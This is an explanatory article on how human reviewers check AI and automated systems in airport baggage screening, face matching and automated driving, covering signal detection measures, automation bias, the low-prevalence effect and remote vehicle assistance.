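# Human review as a safeguard in AI security screening and automated driving

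## What is a human check on an AI system, and how is its reliability measured?

A human check on an AI system, usually called a "human in the loop", requires a person to approve or correct what the system does, or to be able to stop it. Airports, police forces and car companies rely on such checks because a person may catch their AI systems' mistakes, some of which are dangerous. Most measures of how often people catch these mistakes come from psychology experiments on detection.

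At an airport checkpoint, an explosives detector draws a red frame around part of an X-ray image, and a screener decides whether the frame marks a bomb or something harmless. Many airports allow 15 seconds for this decision, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022). When a driverless taxi reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern, its software sends a question to a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and identifies the lane the cones close. This example comes from *Fleet response* (2024), in which the robotaxi company Waymo describes its own remote staff.

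Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, reserve "in the loop" for a person without whose approval nothing happens, and use "on the loop" for a person who watches a machine act by itself and may step in. A screener is in the loop, and the driver of a car that steers itself is on the loop. Hobbs and Li recommend approval where there is plenty of time between decisions, and supervision where a human decision would come too late. Waymo's remote workers do neither, since they do not watch the cars continuously and the software may reject their advice, as the company explains in *Advice, not control* (2026). Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data while a system runs. This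 broader sense covers screeners, drivers and Waymo's remote workers.

The difference matters when attention lapses. A car keeps driving if its supervising driver does nothing, while a bag waits until the screener acts. Waiting looks safer, but a tired screener can press "OK" without really looking. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same habit, "approval fatigue", among people who must repeatedly confirm the steps of AI software agents.

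### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A reviewer's decision about a possible threat has four possible outcomes. A hit is a threat that the reviewer flags, a miss is a threat that the reviewer passes, a false alarm is a harmless case that the reviewer flags, and a correct rejection is a harmless case that the reviewer passes. The same terms apply to driving. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a miss in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, when a remote worker answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo car's software about whether a stopped vehicle was a school bus with active signals.

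The hit rate is the share of threats caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Neither rate is very informative without the other. A screener who sends every bag to a physical search has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, because they haven't distinguished threats from harmless bags.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell threats from harmless cases from the readiness to say "threat". It treats each image as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence, which a single number can stand for. Bags with threats give more evidence on average than harmless bags, but the two distributions overlap, so no cut-off sorts them perfectly. The reviewer flags a bag whenever the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. Lowering the criterion brings more hits and more false alarms together. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between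 the averages of the two distributions, in units of their standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A screener who is guessing has a d′ of 0, while one with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A screener with 90% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, which is also 2.12. By this measure the last two are equally good at detecting threats, but the one with more false alarms needs less evidence before calling for a search.

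The formula assumes that the evidence from harmless bags and the evidence from threats spread equally widely, and for baggage they seem not to. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport screeners judge 128 images, half of them with a prohibited item, under instructions to decide either as usual or more liberally. A sound measure of ability should have stayed put. Instead d′ fell when the criterion became more liberal. Their likely explanation is that some weapons are much easier to see than others, which stretches the distribution for threats. In a second experiment 124 screeners gave confidence ratings, from which Sterchi and colleagues estimated that evidence from harmless bags spreads about half as widely as evidence from threats. They recommend reporting, next to d′, a corrected measure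 with that ratio s built in:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose s is 0.5 and a screener starts with 80% hits and 10% false alarms. If the screener then flags items more readily, until false alarms reach 20%, hits rise to about 86%, not the 90% that the simple formula predicts. The screener's d′ drops from 2.12 to 1.90 with no change in ability. Comparisons of d′ between people, or between a person and a machine, are therefore unreliable when their false-alarm rates differ widely.

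### Ten threats in a million bags

Suppose one million bags go through a checkpoint and ten of them contain a bomb. The detector flags 80% of bags with bombs and 10% of harmless bags. These rates are realistic, since Huegli and colleagues give ranges of 75–90% for hits and 6–20% for false alarms for the advanced machines that European rules require before passengers may leave laptops in their bags. The detector therefore flags 8 of the 10 bombs and 99,999 of the 999,990 harmless bags, so 8 of its 100,007 alarms are correct.

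The share of alarms that are correct is the positive predictive value. If p is the prevalence, meaning the share of cases that contain a target, then

positive predictive value = (p × hit rate) / (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

In the example this comes to 0.008%, or one correct alarm in about 12,500. A better hit rate hardly helps, because even if the detector found all ten bombs, only one alarm in 10,000 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% does more, raising the figure to about one in 1,250, but the person who resolves the alarms would still almost never see a real one.

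Bags that raise no alarm, by contrast, are almost always safe. Of about 900,000 such bags, two hold a bomb, or one in 450,000.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on prevalence, so it can be much higher in an experiment than at a checkpoint, even with the same machine. In the test by Huegli and colleagues, each screener with machine support saw 384 images, 16 of them with a bomb. The simulated detector gave 12 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so roughly one alarm in four was correct. If ten bags in a million contained a bomb, only about one in 12,000 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

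### Why a second check may add little

It is tempting to multiply. If a machine misses 10% of threats and a person misses 20%, then both should miss only 2%. The correct formula for the share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses, given that the machine missed)

and the second factor need not be 20%. If the person misses 60% of the threats that the machine missed, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, three times the hopeful figure. The person still misses 20% of threats overall, but those misses now cluster where they do most harm.

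Such clustering can occur without any contact between person and machine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled this for radiologists who use detection software to look for breast cancer. They write the joint miss rate as the product of the two separate rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Suppose half the threats are easy and half are hard. The machine misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the person misses 5% and 35%, so the averages are again 10% and 20%. If neither affects the other, both miss 0.1% of the easy threats and 6.3% of the hard ones, or 3.2% overall. The covariance is the 1.2 points above the 2% obtained by multiplying the averages. It can also be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer threats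 than independence would predict.

In real data, human and AI errors sometimes overlap strongly and sometimes hardly at all. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates medical studies in which doctors gave an answer before they saw the AI's. In one, 21 endoscopists classified video clips of bowel lesions. Their first answers were wrong in 48% of the readings where the AI was wrong, against 14% where it was right. In a much smaller study of spinal X-rays, the two rates were 22% and 21%, so the errors were close to independent. These rates come from medicine and combine misses with false alarms, so they show that overlap varies by task but can't be used to estimate it for baggage screening.

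Reviewers and machines miss some of the same cases because those cases are hard for both, and seeing the machine's output also influences the reviewer. In an experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners missed 60% of the bombs that the detector had not flagged when electronic devices lay in separate trays, and 82% when the devices stayed inside the bag. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the detector. The difficulty of the task must also explain some of the misses, since the bombs were inside electronic devices and screeners without a detector found even fewer of them overall.

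Reliability also depends on how often harmless bags are flagged. A checkpoint may search a bag when either the machine or the person flags it, or only when both do. The table continues the example, with a machine and a person who each flag 10% of harmless bags. In the columns for overlapping errors, the person misses 60% of the threats that the machine misses and flags 40% of the harmless bags that the machine flags.

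| Who can trigger a search | Threats missed, independent errors | Threats missed, overlapping errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Person alone | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Either one | 2% | 6% | 19% | 16% |
| Only both together | 28% | 24% | 1% | 4% |

Searching every bag that either the human or the machine flags misses fewer threats but nearly doubles the number of searches, from 100,000 to 190,000 per million bags if their errors are independent. Searching only the bags that both flag removes most false alarms but misses more than twice as many threats as the machine would alone. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring agreement can give better overall accuracy when targets are rare, and that searching when either flags can do so when targets are common. But overall accuracy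 is a poor goal for a checkpoint, because with ten bombs in a million bags, searching nothing is 99.999% accurate.

Often the person makes the final decision and may clear the machine's alarms as well as add new ones. The system then misses whatever the person misses, even if the machine detected it. With the numbers in the table, if the alarms do not influence the person, the miss rate rises from 10% to 20% with no reduction in false alarms. The arrangement can only help if the alarms change what the person sees or decides.

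### Automation bias and the decline of attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. A person may act on a wrong alarm, or may overlook a threat because no alarm came (an omission error). The rarity of threats explains much of this bias. A screener learns from experience that unflagged bags are safe, because hundreds of thousands of them pass before one contains a threat. The same screener also learns that alarms are usually false, and so can be inclined both to ignore alarms and to trust unflagged bags during a single shift.

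Attention also fades in long watching tasks where little happens, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people, based on experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. Huegli and colleagues report that European rules require baggage screeners to take a break of at least 10 minutes after at most 20 minutes of continuous image screening. Screeners have to make a decision about every bag, whereas a driver who supervises an automated car may have nothing to decide for hours.

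*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's two remaining jobs are to watch the system and to take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may operate the controls like a beginner. It also requires a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense. An operator who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual and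 a lighter workload.

Human monitoring is no more reliable. An alarm can replace human attention, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The computer was given the job because it does it better than the person who is now supposed to check it. If it weighs more factors, and more quickly, than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

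The claim about the impossible task fits a supervisor who could find a mistake only by redoing the computer's work, but it is too strong for some other kinds of checking. A checker who is less accurate than the computer on average can still catch its errors if the two make mistakes on different cases. Strigini and colleagues argue that a program that was especially good at detecting the cancers radiologists find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others. The same reasoning applies when a person checks a program. In a study of knee scans that Campagner and colleagues include, radiologists were right 76% of the time and a simulated AI 80%, yet the radiologists' first readings were right in 73% of the cases that the AI got wrong. After they saw the AI's answers, their final accuracy was only 77%, because they also kept most of their own mistakes where the AI had been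 right.

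## What do human reviewers do at checkpoints and in automated driving?

At an airport checkpoint, a machine scans each cabin bag, a screener looks at the image, and a second screener searches the bag if something in the image looks wrong. In automated driving, the human may sit behind the wheel or hundreds of kilometres away. They may steer the car, watch it, or only respond to queries from its software.

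### The path of a cabin bag

A conveyor carries the bag through an X-ray machine. Conventional machines produce flat images, often two taken about 90° apart, in which objects overlap. Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray views into a three-dimensional image, which the screener can rotate to see behind a laptop. Software then checks the image for explosives and draws a frame around anything suspicious. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), the detector must also raise an alarm at any item that would prevent it from detecting an explosive.

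The screener clears the bag or rejects it, usually well within the 15 seconds that many airports allow. In an experiment reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), professional screeners typically took a little over three seconds on an image that contained a bomb. Under European rules, a screener who cannot tell whether a bag contains a prohibited article must reject it or screen it again.

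A colleague then searches the rejected bag by swabbing it for traces of explosive or opening it. The searcher has to find the right bag, then the right object inside it. At new CT lanes planned for Dallas Fort Worth, cameras will photograph the contents of each bin and the system will show the photograph next to the X-ray image, according to Community Impact's *New scanning technology planned for Dallas Fort Worth International Airport in 2026* (2025).

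Screeners very rarely meet a real weapon. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for US checkpoints, screened 1.9 billion carry-on items in 2023 and stopped 6,737 firearms. That is about one gun for every 280,000 items, not counting the guns that officers missed. Bombs are much rarer. Airports therefore add artificial targets. Threat image projection inserts stored pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether the response was right. In covert tests, testers carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Huegli and colleagues report that these two methods together raise the share of bags with a target to about 2–4%.

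### Who resolves an alarm

When the detector draws a frame around a possible explosive on the screen, airports follow one of two procedures. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener studies the framed area and decides whether the alarm is correct. In an automated decision, the airport searches every bag that triggers an alarm, whatever the screener thinks.

On-screen resolution avoids many searches. With the detector from the earlier example, an automated decision sends about 100,000 harmless bags per million to the search table. A screener could have cleared most of them from the image, but could also dismiss correct alarms. Huegli and colleagues found that some countries keep on-screen resolution because searching every flagged bag would slow the checkpoint. They still recommend the automated decision, provided that screeners keep inspecting the images for guns, knives and any bombs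 the detector missed.

European rules have moved the same way. Under the 2023 regulation, airports must resolve every alarm from an explosives detector by screening the bag again with an additional method. Detectors installed before July 2023 are exempt as long as the airport uses them without software for finding other prohibited items. With these detectors, the screener may still resolve an alarm on the screen, unless the identity of the article is unclear. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amends several other parts of the aviation security rules but leaves these provisions unchanged.

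Hold bags, by contrast, travel on conveyors out of passengers' sight to a machine that scans them all and clears most of them. Screeners see only the images that raise an alarm. In an older report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on one such machine, the CTX 5000, Maguire and Dunn describe the screener's task as telling genuine threats from innocent bags that set off the machine. Reviewing only the alarms lets a handful of people handle thousands of bags an hour, but if the machine misses a bomb, no screener will see the image.

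### Automatic detection of guns and knives

Explosives detectors do not detect guns or knives, so until recently finding these in cabin bags depended entirely on people. Software that does this is called automated prohibited items detection (APID). The US government tested one such algorithm at Las Vegas airport in 2021, according to Airport Improvement's *S&T-Funded Weapons Detection Algorithm Studied*. Regular use began later and is still limited.

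The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, coordinates the laboratory tests. By 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) listed the products of only two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, as meeting the first of three European performance standards for this software. A listing doesn't by itself permit an airport to use a product, because approval is up to each state (ECAC, *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*). The Netherlands approved the Smiths algorithm in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024). In January 2026, Frankfurt Airport began using detection software regularly on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals. Fraport, the airport's operator, describes this as a first in Europe in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* and states that security staff make the final decisions about the items the software finds.

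In the United States, SeeTrue announced in July 2026 that its software had TSA certification for one type of CT scanner and was running at several airports in World Cup host cities. The software shows its findings on the screen officers already use, according to HSToday's *SeeTrue's AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification*. Smiths Detection received a certification in August (Pack, 2026). These products need CT scanners, which many US lanes lack. The TSA estimates that at current funding CT will not reach every US checkpoint until fiscal year 2049, according to *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), given to Congress by A4A, the US airlines' trade association.

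### Which bags still get a human look

European law no longer requires a person to look at every cabin bag. A screener must view every image from a conventional X-ray scanner, but the 2023 regulation lets airports use APID software instead to analyse images from an explosives detection system. An airport that relies on the software needs a screener only for the bags that raise an alarm. The industry calls this "image on alarm", and Bielby (2026) reports in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that the Smiths product is approved for it.

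In Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence*, Bruno Faviero, who co-founded a company that develops detection software, described how such software can gradually take over most image review. At first it only flags items, and operators still look at every image. Then it takes over the search for particular items. In one country it searched for lighters, which turned up in 10% of bags, and saved operators several seconds per image. Later it clears some low-density bags by itself. In the end, operators see only the bags that the software can't classify with confidence, which Faviero, as a vendor, estimated at less than 5% of the total.

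There is a good case for image on alarm. Suppose ten bags in a million contain a weapon, and the software sends 50,000 bags to screeners, including eight of those ten. Screeners then see a weapon in one of every 6,250 images, compared with one in 100,000 when they viewed every bag. They can also spend more time on each image and may find it easier to stay attentive.

The drawback is that nobody looks at the images of the two weapons that the software missed. If the screener may also dismiss alarms after viewing the image, a bag is searched only when both the software and the screener flag it. This arrangement missed the most threats in the earlier table. European rules prevent screeners from dismissing real explosives in this way, because every explosives alarm leads to further screening. Guns and knives can still be missed this way, because the rules let a screener dismiss those alarms once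 satisfied that they are harmless.

Image on alarm also interferes with how airports test screeners. Threat image projection adds a fake weapon to an ordinary image, but a screener who sees only alarms never opens the ordinary images. ECAC (2026) reported in February that its technical experts were planning a concept paper on threat image projection for APID software and for image on alarm, so Frankfurt had begun regular use of the software before shared European guidance on this existed. Fraport describes the software as a help to staff who analyse images, which leaves open whether they look at bags without an alarm. Few products have approval and many lanes lack CT, so screeners probably still looked at images of most cabin bags in late 2026.

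### Screening from another room

Reviewers can view X-ray images away from the checkpoint lane. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport planned remote X-ray analysis for 2014 and 2015, along with lanes that separate cleared bags from the others, according to a presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Some remote screening now crosses borders. ASDNews' *Smiths Detection Delivers Fully Automated International Remote Baggage Screening System* (2026) reports the launch of a system for baggage travelling between South Korea and the United States.

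Screeners who work in a separate room are away from the noise and can't see the queue growing. The system can also send each image to whichever screener is free, so nobody has to keep up with one particular belt. However, the screener can't see the passenger or the bag itself, or talk to the colleague who will search it, and so has to convey everything through the mark on the image.

Remote screening would also allow more thorough testing. At an ordinary lane, a test system can only add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, since the screener would notice a scan with no matching bag. Hold-baggage screeners never see the luggage, so some systems show them complete stored images of bags, with and without threats. Including harmless bags lets testers measure false alarms as well as hits. The same method could work for remote screeners of cabin bags.

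### Face matching

A face-matching system checks whether the traveller is the person shown in the identity document. At US checkpoints the TSA uses a terminal called CAT-2, which Community Impact mentions in connection with Denver's airport. Its camera photographs the traveller, software compares the picture with the one on the document, and an officer sees the result and decides whether to let the traveller continue.

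Officers have a smaller role at an automated border gate. The gate opens when the software finds a match, and the officer mainly deals with the people it rejects. Most of them are genuine travellers whose photograph is out of date or whose face the camera captured poorly. An impostor whom the software accepts may never meet an officer. This resembles image on alarm, in which a person reviews only the images the machine flags.

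### How much the car does by itself

The usual scale for automated driving is J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International. Its six levels classify a system by how much of the driving task it performs continuously. The task includes steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to whatever is on the road.

- **Level 0:** the human does all the continuous driving, though the car may brake in an emergency.
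- **Level 1:** the system controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the system controls both, and the driver must watch the road throughout.
- **Level 3:** the system does the whole task under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system does the whole task under set conditions and can bring the car to a safe state without help.
- **Level 5:** the system can drive wherever and whenever a human could.

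Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. Robotaxis such as Waymo's, which need no driver but sometimes need remote help, are Level 4.

The driver's job changes substantially between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the driver has to notice the system's mistakes, whereas at Level 3 the system has to detect when it needs the driver to take over.

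### In the driver's seat

A driver who supervises a Level 2 car sees the same road, mirrors and instruments as any other driver, and some cars also display the lanes and vehicles that the system has detected. The car may warn a driver who looks away for too long, but it usually does not warn of its own errors, because a system that fails to detect a lorry cannot alert the driver to it. The car continues with the error unless the driver intervenes, and the time available to react therefore depends on the traffic. At 110 km/h a car covers about 31 metres per second, so it travels about 60 metres if the driver takes two seconds to notice a mistake and respond.

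A test driver has nearly the same view and the same few seconds to react, but works for the developer, sitting in a prototype of an automated driving system, often one meant for Level 4, and taking over when it goes wrong. The prototype can do the whole driving task, so the test driver may have nothing to do for long periods and gets less practice at catching errors as the system improves. Some test cars carry a second employee, who watches the software's output on a laptop while the driver watches the road.

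### From a distance

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compares competing definitions of remote operation. In the SAE standard, remote assistance means giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle when it encounters a situation it cannot handle. The assistant might identify an object, interpret a police officer's hand signals or authorise a manoeuvre the software has proposed, but the vehicle still controls its own motion. Remote driving means performing some or all of the driving task in real time, with direct commands for steering, braking and acceleration.

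The remote assistant sees the vehicle's camera images and usually a question from its software. The assistant has more time to answer when the vehicle has stopped at the kerb than when it is blocking a junction. If no answer comes, the vehicle stays where it is unless its software finds a solution on its own. A wrong answer can be worse than none, as in the school-bus case in Austin.

A remote driver needs a continuous video feed and has slightly less time to react than a driver in the car, because the pictures arrive late. With a delay of a fifth of a second, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h is almost 3 metres further on than the screen shows. If the remote driver stops responding or the connection fails, the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe stop. In event-based remote driving, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the person takes over only when the automated system can't solve a problem,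 and then hands the task back.

Some remote commands fit neither definition. A remote worker who isn't steering may still order a safe stop, release a vehicle so that it can start, switch off the automated system or sound the horn. Shi and colleagues report a proposal to call this "remote intervention", which differs from advice because it overrides the vehicle. The term "remote management" is even less settled. A document discussed at the United Nations uses it for remote driving, monitoring and assistance, while some researchers use it only for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching vehicles or talking to passengers. A company's statement that it does no remote driving therefore means little unless we know which of these commands its staff can give.

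### Approving, correcting and vetoing

A remote worker who moderates a vehicle's behaviour approves, corrects or vetoes what it plans to do. If a delivery van blocks a driverless car's lane and the car's software proposes crossing the centre line to get past, the worker can approve the plan, indicate a different path, or keep the car where it is. If the car must wait for approval, not responding has the same effect as a veto.

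A driver who supervises a Level 2 car also moderates it, but the car performs its manoeuvres without waiting for approval. The driver can correct the steering or veto a manoeuvre by braking, but only after the car has begun to act. If the driver does nothing, the manoeuvre goes ahead.

The table compares the roles. For drivers and remote workers the entries describe typical arrangements, since much depends on the system.

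| Role | Time available | Frequency of real threats or errors | Feedback | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener who views every cabin bag | Often up to 15 seconds | About one gun found per 280,000 items in the US; tests raise targets to 2–4% of bags | Immediate on test images; search results for rejected bags; rarely any on missed threats | The bag waits |
| Screener who views alarms only | Potentially longer, with fewer images | Higher per image, but most alarms are still false | Search results for rejected bags; none on bags without an alarm | A flagged bag waits; an unflagged bag has already gone through |
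| Officer at a face-matching terminal | A few seconds | Impostors are rare; false rejections are more common | Rarely any when an impostor passes | The traveller waits; at an automated gate, a match opens the gate anyway |
| Driver of a Level 2 car | Seconds or less, usually without warning | Varies by system and road, with long stretches between errors | Immediate when the car errs; none on a lapse that happens to do no harm | The car carries on |
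| Test driver | Seconds or less, usually without warning | Frequent in early prototypes, rare in mature ones | As for a Level 2 driver, plus recordings of the drive | The car carries on |
| Remote assistant | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | High per request, since the software asks when it is unsure | The vehicle's next movement, if the worker stays connected | The vehicle waits or finds its own solution |
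| Remote driver | Seconds or less, minus the video delay | Each event-based session starts with a problem the software could not solve | Continuous video, slightly late | The vehicle must stop by itself |

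## Why do screeners miss threats that are visible in the image?

Screeners who inspect every bag without help from software still miss weapons that are visible in the X-ray image. Sometimes they never look at the weapon, or they look at it and mistake it for something harmless, or they find a water bottle and overlook the knife beside it. Real threats are also so rare that screeners come to expect none, which makes them search less thoroughly and need more evidence before they flag a bag.

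### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of letter displays, mammograms, road scenes and baggage images.

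Much of the effect is a shift of criterion, and the shift makes sense for someone who just wants to make as few errors as possible. Signal detection theory gives the best place for the criterion. It is the point where the evidence is this many times as common among bags with weapons as among harmless bags:

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the prevalence. For a screener with a d′ of 3 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the formula gives 1 if half the bags contain a weapon. The criterion is then midway between the two averages, and the screener misses 7% of weapons and flags 7% of harmless bags. If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, the formula gives 99. In 10,000 bags, the old criterion would produce about 7 misses and 660 false alarms. The new criterion cuts the false alarms to about 12, but the screener misses 51 of the 100 weapons.

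Airports regard a miss as worse than a needless search. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence is back in the middle. With ten bombs in a million bags, a miss would have to be about 100,000 times as bad, and a bomb on an aircraft probably is that much worse than a few minutes at the search table. But screeners experience the consequences of needless searches every day and almost never see those of a miss.

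*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of how people search when targets are rare (in 1–30% of images) and when they are common (in 40–60%). When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The true shift in willingness may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

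People may see targets less well when targets are rare, even if d′ is unchanged. For baggage images, d′ normally rises when people become less ready to say "threat", so if it stays level, they may have lost some real ability. Changes in eye movements may explain such a loss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review by Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and take longer to reach the target. They are also less likely to recognise the target once they have looked at it.

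Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory with two thresholds. The identification threshold is how much evidence a person needs before calling an object a target, and the quitting threshold is how long the person searches before answering that there is none. When targets are rare, the identification threshold rises and the quitting threshold falls.

Haste alone can't explain the effect, because people's criterion for reporting a target can shift without their rushing. Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of simulated bags, which made "target" the routine answer. People raised more false alarms but did not answer "target" any faster, according to the abstract reprinted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010).

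The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of images with many targets, with feedback after each answer, raised the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected from a shift of criterion. Threat image projection works on a similar principle.

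### Very rare items, and common ones

Some kinds of threat appear at checkpoints less often than others. In 2013 Mitroff and Biggs used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of bags for 78 prohibited items. Thirty of these items each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, and players found them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports these figures and says the data covered about 200 million searches.

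Mitroff and Biggs report in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). Each tenfold drop in frequency therefore lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. But the game can't fully separate rarity from unfamiliarity, because a player who has seen a stick of dynamite only twice doesn't expect to see one and has also hardly learned what it looks like. Professionals study pictures of bombs in training, so the 27% shouldn't be taken as a prediction for them.

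Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners find prohibited items more often than laboratory studies of rarity assume, because they also look for liquids and other things that passengers forget to unpack. These finds may not help them detect bombs, even though they should keep screeners in the habit of finding things. The University of Southampton's *visual search and the prevalence effect* reports that when one kind of target is more common than another, such as bottles compared with explosives, people find the common kind regularly at the expense of the rare kind.

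### Students and professionals

Most participants in these experiments were not screeners, but the effect also appears in trained people. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, including radiologists and airport officers. In 2013 Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz found that newly trained US airport officers also missed more threats when threats were rare. A burst of frequent targets with feedback made the officers more willing to report threats, even after threats became rare again. Sterchi and colleagues note that d′ was lower at low prevalence in that study, which could mean that the officers searched less effectively and also became more reluctant to flag a bag.

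The size of the effect at a real checkpoint is harder to predict. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every image whether they were right, since the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Screeners rarely get such feedback on ordinary bags, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect. They may also understate it, because shifts grow as targets become rarer. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2–5% of images, and real bombs are thousands of times rarer than that. Few experiments have gone below 1%, because measuring a miss rate with so few targets takes an enormous number of images.

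### Looking without recognising

An eye tracker records where a person looks, so researchers can use it to distinguish search errors from recognition errors. A person makes a search error by never looking at the target, and a recognition error by looking at it but still answering that there is none.

The method comes from medicine. Kundel and Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists looking for small nodules in chest X-rays, and they subdivided the recognition errors by how long the gaze stayed near the missed nodule. They assumed that a radiologist who looked for less than 600 milliseconds had not picked the nodule out from the background, and that one who looked longer had noticed it and judged it harmless. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that search errors made up about 30% of the misses, brief looks 25% and long looks 45%. The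 600-millisecond cutoff is a convention, and a long look might also mean that the radiologist never made sense of the shape.

In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 young adults search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives, which were present in 20% of the images. In the first session, the participants missed 29% of the knives, and in 54% of those misses they had looked at the knife. In the study by Sterchi and colleagues, 18 professional screeners looked directly at the prohibited item in only 71–74% of the images that contained one.

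People sometimes notice a threat without looking at it directly, because they also see things from the corner of the eye. McCarley's participants reported 54% of the knives that their gaze never came near.

Screeners can look straight at a knife and not see it because X-ray images look very little like ordinary photographs. Donnelly and colleagues explain that software usually colours organic materials orange, metals blue, and materials in between green. Most explosives appear orange, but so do food and clothes. Each point shows the average of everything the X-rays passed through there, so where a blade lies across a book, the overlap may turn green and obscure the knife's outline. The screener has to work out which patches of colour belong to the same object, and then what that object is.

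In experiments that Donnelly and colleagues describe, people were more likely to overlook the target, and more likely to look at it without recognising it, when objects overlapped. Showing the objects at different depths reduced the problem. This suggests that CT scanners may help, though the experiments did not use CT images of bags.

Colour gives screeners only limited help because they have to look for blue-black guns and orange explosives at the same time. People who know that the target is red can ignore everything that isn't red, but people searching for two colours look at many objects of neither colour.

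### The second item in a bag

Someone who has found one target becomes more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists used to call this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the searcher stopped, content with the first find. Researchers now prefer "subsequent search misses", because the searcher often keeps looking and still misses the second target. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the likely causes are a bias towards things that resemble the first find and the mental effort used on that find.

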